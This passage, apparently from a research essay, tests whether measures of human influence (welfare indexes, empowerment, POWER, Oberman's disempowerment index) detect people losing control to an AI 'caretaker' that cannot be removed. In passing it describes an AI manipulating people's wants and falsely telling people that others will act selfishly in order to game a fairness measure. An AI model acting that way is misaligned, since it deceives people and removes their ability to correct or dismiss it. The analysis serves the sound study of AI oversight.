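This version, with their preferred setting, strongly favours equality. Two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0, while one with 3 bits and one with none score −0.17. If two people each start with one yes-or-no choice, no gain to one of them, however large, can make up for taking away the other's choice. But the formula starts from what each individual can do alone, so a million voters with −1 bit each would still score below a million subjects with 0. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of calculating the power of groups to reach shared goals. A measure of influence needs something like this, since people often influence their society only by acting together.

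Oberman's model describes one person and one adviser. A further problem is that it compares people's results with what they could achieve alone when the AI arrived, and assumes that this baseline never changes. Oberman acknowledges that unassisted skills decline with disuse. If people who once achieved 0.6 a round alone could now manage only 0.3, their guaranteed value would fall to 0.03, and they would be getting 0.93 a round with the AI. Updating the baseline to 0.3, which might seem more accurate, would move the index from −0.36 to −0.63, so it would show a larger gain because people had become more helpless.

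The measures also depend, to different degrees, on which goals are counted. Oberman's index uses one known set of goals, those the person had at the start. He defines guaranteed value separately for every possible goal, so some comparisons do not require choosing which goals to count. If people can secure at least as much in one society as in another, whatever their goals, the first gives them at least as much power. Many pairs of societies cannot be ranked this way. Oberman gives the example of a rich person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel. Each has an advantage the other lacks, so ranking them requires deciding how much each goal matters.

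Finally, a steward can change what people want, which Oberman acknowledges his model leaves out. Suppose the AI in his benevolent example persuades the person to prefer the easy task, which she then does every day. She gets 0 a round by her original wants and 1 by her new ones. The index is 1 if the calculation keeps the old wants and 0 if it uses the new ones for both sides of the comparison. Her guaranteed value is 0.1 either way, because the AI could still direct her to whichever task she did not want.

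Heitzig and Potham's measure does not depend on what people currently want, so people would not score higher on it because they had stopped wanting cars. But the AI may score higher by misleading people. In one of their examples, each of two people does better by cooperating if she expects the other to act selfishly. When both cooperate, each reaches her goal with probability ¾. When only one cooperates, her chance is ⅓ and the other's is 1. An AI trying to share power fairly would therefore do best by convincing each of them, falsely, that the other would be selfish.

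## Is a measure that misses the loss invalid?

Six of the seventeen ways of scoring the five cases pass the test. Most of the figures are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. In the last column, "yes" means the caretaker scores clearly below revocable delegation and the measure passes the whole test. "Slightly" means the caretaker scores lower, but by too little to pass. A higher score is supposed to mean more influence, except in the last row.

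| Measure | Self-government | Revocable delegation | Obedient steward | Caretaker | Harmful ruler | Caretaker below revocable delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare index | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Labour's share of GDP | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Slightly |
| Corporate decisions that people make | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Slightly |
| Clarity of the laws | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
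| Turnout at elections | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | No |
| People's own rating of their say (0 to 10) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | No |
| Decisions to overrule that take effect | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Decisions to remove that take effect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Empowerment, three contested questions (bits) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Empowerment, all 23 questions (bits) | 23 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 0 | Slightly |
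| POWER, random goals | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| POWER, ten ordinary goals | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Slightly |
| Reachable goals, eight rival futures (bits) | 2.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Reachable goals, sixteen compatible wishes (bits) | 3.3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | Slightly |
| Guaranteed value, counting all reliance | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | No |
| Guaranteed value, counting only reliance people cannot end | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Yes |
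| Disempowerment index (higher is worse) | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 | No |

The conversation ratings by Sharma and colleagues would add another "no", because all five societies could score equally well on them.

Four formulas appear twice because each passes or fails depending on what the researcher chooses to count. Judging whether empowerment is a valid measure of influence therefore requires knowing which questions it covers.

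### Two accounts of validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute it is supposed to measure exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid on this account because heat makes mercury expand.

Moving from revocable delegation to the caretaker takes away people's say but leaves their welfare the same. The welfare index stays at 0.9, turnout at 0.7, the survey answer at 8 and the disempowerment index at −0.36. Because none of them changes when people lose their say, on this account none of them measures influence in this case.

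In ordinary societies, however, influence usually improves welfare, so a welfare index would eventually fall if people lost influence. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows why such a causal link is not enough for validity. If it were, a survey of holiday travel could be a valid test of intelligence, since intelligence may raise income and income pays for holidays. Likewise, so many other things affect a welfare index that it reveals little about influence.

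Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can judge an instrument without knowing what it is for. He thinks Borsboom and his colleagues would have to call the holiday survey a valid but very bad test of intelligence. He doubts that this helps anyone, because researchers call an instrument valid to signal that others can use it. But if a score had to respond to every change in the attribute and to nothing else, no intelligence test would be valid, since motivation and mood also affect the results.

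This matters for the measures marked "slightly". Empowerment over all 23 questions responds to the loss of influence, but it responds much more when a harmful ruler takes away votes on minor matters. A government would therefore learn little from it about whether people were losing control of their society. The test requires more than some response, but much less than a perfect one.

Larroulet Philippi also discusses a medical example that resembles the steward more closely. Researchers often measure depression with a seventeen-question scale that includes questions about sleep. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga pointed out that a drug could improve people's scores and pass for an antidepressant just by helping them sleep. A steward does much the same to a welfare index that people use as a sign of influence, because it produces the benefits that influence usually brings without the influence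 itself.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick instead treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score. He applies this to social indicators such as school dropout rates as well as to tests. On his account, a score of 0.9 on a welfare index can be valid evidence that the caretaker's subjects live well without being valid evidence that they are in control.

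Messick names two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow, leaving out an important part of what it should cover. Turnout is too narrow because it measures how many people vote but not whether the results take effect. A measure can also be too broad, so that something irrelevant raises or lowers the score. For example, a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test gets a better mark without reading any better. Similarly, the caretaker scores well on the clarity of its laws because it has nobody to compromise with.

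Messick also thinks that the consequences of using a measure bear on its validity only when they come from one of these faults. Suppose a minister sees record welfare figures, takes them as proof that people are in control and gives up the power to dismiss the AI. The harm comes from a measure that left out influence, so it counts against using the measure that way. Now suppose an accurate measure of influence persuades people to refuse a caretaker, and they live less well as a result. Messick would treat that as a problem of social policy, not a fault in the measure.

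Borsboom and colleagues would leave all this out of the definition, because they think validity is a fact about the instrument. Both accounts still imply that, in the caretaker case, a welfare index is an invalid measure of disempowerment, though it may be an excellent measure of how people live. Borsboom and colleagues would say it measures something other than influence, and Messick would say it supports conclusions about welfare but not about influence.

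### Checking measures against one another

AI researchers often skip this kind of checking. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, offer a method for checking a measure when there is no trusted one to compare it with. They ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for the same thing should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks for different things, but many did not. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for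 the same one. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. This score is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model.

Their method can be applied to the table above, with the five societies in place of the models. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the societies in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

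| | Correlation with the welfare index | With decisions to overrule | With decisions to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own rating of their say | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Clarity of the laws | 0.89 | 0.16 | −0.29 |
| Reachable goals, eight rival futures | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The survey is supposed to measure influence, but it ranks the five societies in the same order as the welfare index. The count of reachable goals behaves as a measure of influence should.

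These correlations come from invented scores for five societies, so the exact figures mean little. But they show how much a correlation can depend on which societies a researcher includes. Leaving out the obedient steward and the caretaker raises the survey's correlation with the power to remove whoever governs from 0 to 0.87. In a world with no stewards, the survey would therefore look like a good measure of influence.

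This supports Borsboom and colleagues' warning that researchers should study how an attribute produces a score, not how it relates to other attributes. When a benchmark fails one of their checks, which uses answers to individual questions, Desai and colleagues treat the failure as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the benchmark is invalid.

### Does the test assume its own answer?

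A critic could say that the test is circular. The definition of the caretaker includes the loss of human influence, so any measure that misses the loss automatically fails.

Calibration always assumes something. A technician who puts a thermometer in melting ice assumes that the ice is at 0°C, but the thermometer can still read 3°C. In the same way, the definition of the caretaker settles what has happened to its subjects but not how labour's share of GDP or the number of reachable goals will change. The test does not bear on whether the loss is bad or whether AI is taking away people's influence today, and using it to prove either claim would beg the question.

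A critic might instead reject the definition and say that having influence just means getting what you want. A measure of satisfied wishes would then be valid, and the caretaker's subjects would have lost very little. The test does not refute this view, but the view implies that an AI that overrides people whenever it disagrees with them could empower them more than a badly run democracy does, which few people who worry about disempowerment would believe.

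A better objection comes from the first condition set by Borsboom and colleagues, that the attribute being measured must exist. Whether people can dismiss the caretaker is a question of fact, but it is less clear that a society has a total quantity of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that their scale of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest. They add that any assessment involves judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. If there is no such total, no single number can be a valid measure of it. A measure could still report people's influence over particular decisions, such as the law on cars or the removal of a government.

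### A society outside all the data

A defender of welfare indexes could say that they are a fair guide to influence among existing countries, but that a society run by a steward is outside their range. Nobody has observed such a society, and statisticians rightly distrust conclusions far outside the range of their data. Larroulet Philippi notes that a mercury thermometer stops responding once the mercury freezes, yet nobody concludes that it never measured temperature. Similarly, psychologists who have validated a questionnaire in France do not assume that it works in Chile.

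Anyone who defends the measure as valid within a limited range should also say where that range ends, because people would rely on the measure most near that limit. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so an explorer heading for the South Pole needs a different thermometer, even if a mercury one worked well at home. Welfare is also an unreliable guide to how much power people have among existing countries, as Kuwait shows.

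The objection is stronger against surveys than against measures calculated by formula, such as a welfare index or empowerment. A formula gives a score for any fully described society, so applying it to a society under a steward requires no data. The survey scores in the table are guesses about what people would answer. Contented people might know that they had no say, in which case the survey would work better than the table suggests.

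Experiments could reduce the guesswork. Messick thinks some of the best evidence about a score comes from checking whether it changes as theory predicts when researchers intervene. Researchers could give groups of volunteers a shared budget for a month and put an AI in charge of it. Half the groups could dismiss the AI by majority vote, and half could not. If the AI produced the same results for every group, a survey of how much say people have should show a difference between the two halves. Losing control of a small budget for a month is trivial compared with losing control of a government, but if the survey missed the small loss, there would be little reason to trust it to detect the large one.

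### Would it flag every useful delegation?

People delegate decisions all the time, and they would soon ignore a measure that raised the alarm whenever they did. Kulveit and colleagues left open how to tell helpful delegation from harmful delegation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for the armed forces, where small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. It suggests watching for such losses with methods like those used in time-series forecasting.

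Labour's share of GDP fails the test because it cannot tell useful delegation from displacement. Sharma and colleagues avoid this mistake when rating conversations by distinguishing disempowerment from deference, so following an AI's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment. Their ratings make the opposite error, because they cannot detect the loss of power under the caretaker.

Any real measure will sometimes make mistakes, and somebody has to choose which kind to risk. Doctors describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose a country has made 1,000 delegations to AI, of which 20 are irrevocable, and has two alarms to choose from:

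- Alarm A has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60%. It finds all 20 irrevocable delegations and also flags 392 harmless ones.
- Alarm B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%. It finds 12 irrevocable delegations, misses 8 and raises no false alarms.

Both alarms score 0.6 on a common measure of how strongly a condition affects a test result, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Larroulet Philippi uses this formula to argue that no neutral ranking of such tests exists, because the better choice depends on the purpose. A parliament about to sign an irreversible handover should use alarm A, because it can accept 392 unnecessary inquiries but not eight permanent mistakes. A journalist who wants to accuse a government of having lost control should use alarm B.

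False alarms need not be a serious problem, because an official could follow up each flag by checking whether people can take the decision back and whether they ever have. Often there will be no simple answer. For example, many parliaments cannot overrule an independent central bank's decision on interest rates, but they can change the law that gives the bank its powers. People have more influence over such a bank than over a caretaker and less than over an ordinary ministry, so a good measure would place it between the two.

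### One model, two questions

The last objection is that a measure may be designed to credit an AI's benevolence. Oberman's disempowerment index, for example, deliberately subtracts the help an AI actually gives. Someone deciding whether to license an AI adviser might reasonably want to know whether people end up better or worse off overall.

A further reason was that he needed a power measure that quantifies how much a person has lost by her own standards. Empowerment cannot do this because it has no connection to anything she wants, so we cannot tell from a loss of two bits what she can still achieve.

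All this justifies the index as a record of net harm, and the caretaker's −0.36 reflects a real gain in welfare. But revocable delegation gets the same score, so the index can't help anyone choose between the two. Guaranteed value, which comes from the same model, can distinguish them. The index measures whether she is better off than she would have been without the AI, while guaranteed value is what she could still secure if the AI stopped being kind.

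The name "disempowerment index" is misleading, though neither number is wrong. Messick thought the label on a measure carries hidden judgments, which people then act on. A reader who sees a disempowerment index of −0.36 will conclude that people have gained power. "Net loss" would be a more accurate name.

The benevolence credit, the gap between what people get and what they can secure, shows how much of their welfare depends on the AI's continuing goodwill. It is 0.90 under the caretaker and 0.36 under revocable delegation, if people can end all their reliance. Even someone who cares only about welfare should want to know these figures.

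### What a passing measure needs

A measure can pass the test and still be poor. POWER passes even with random goals that nobody has. The count of reachable goals passes when it treats the population as one person, but it scores an individual voter in a close election below a caretaker's subject. Heitzig and Potham, who proposed that count, did not study how people affect one another's power, although most political influence consists of persuading and organising other people.

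**A measure of power should respond to what people could change, not only to what they get.** Guaranteed value can easily fail to do this. Suppose nobody, including the AI, can alter a constitution that gives everyone a life worth 0.9. People's guaranteed value for such a life is 0.9, well above the 0.6 of self-government, although they can change nothing. Oberman requires a measure of power to track steering rather than luck. He meets this requirement by defining a person's power as her guaranteed values for every possible goal. Someone who wanted what the constitution forbids would have a guaranteed value of 0.

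Nobody can calculate a value for every possible goal, but a researcher could use pairs of opposite goals and keep the lower score of each pair. Suppose people under revocable delegation can either keep cars legal or ban them. They score 1 on both goals, so the pair scores 1. If an unchangeable rule bans cars, they score 0 on keeping cars legal and 1 on the ban, so the pair scores 0. This method also gives no credit for outcomes that would happen regardless, which Chin and colleagues don't count as control.

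A measure needs to separate revocable from irrevocable delegation, with one figure for how often people follow their AI and another for how much of that they could stop. The second figure should reflect practice as well as law. One country might be able to dismiss its AI within a week by a simple majority and run its hospitals without it, while another might need ten years, a two-thirds majority and engineers it no longer has. Researchers could record the time and majority required, and how much welfare people would lose by dismissing the AI. They would have to repeat these measurements, because heavy reliance can erode people's skills until a revocable delegation becomes irrevocable.

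**It reports welfare as a separate number.** Suppose a government averages the welfare index with a removal score, which is the share of decisions to remove whoever governs that take effect. Revocable delegation scores 0.95, self-government 0.8, the caretaker 0.45 and the harmful ruler 0.1. The average fails the test because the caretaker and the harmful ruler are 0.35 apart, although people can remove neither. A caretaker could also raise its score by making people healthier, without giving them any more say. Reported separately, the caretaker's scores would be 0.9 for welfare and 0 for removal, and the harmful ruler's would be 0.2 and 0. Readers could then see that people control neither ruler but live much better under the caretaker.
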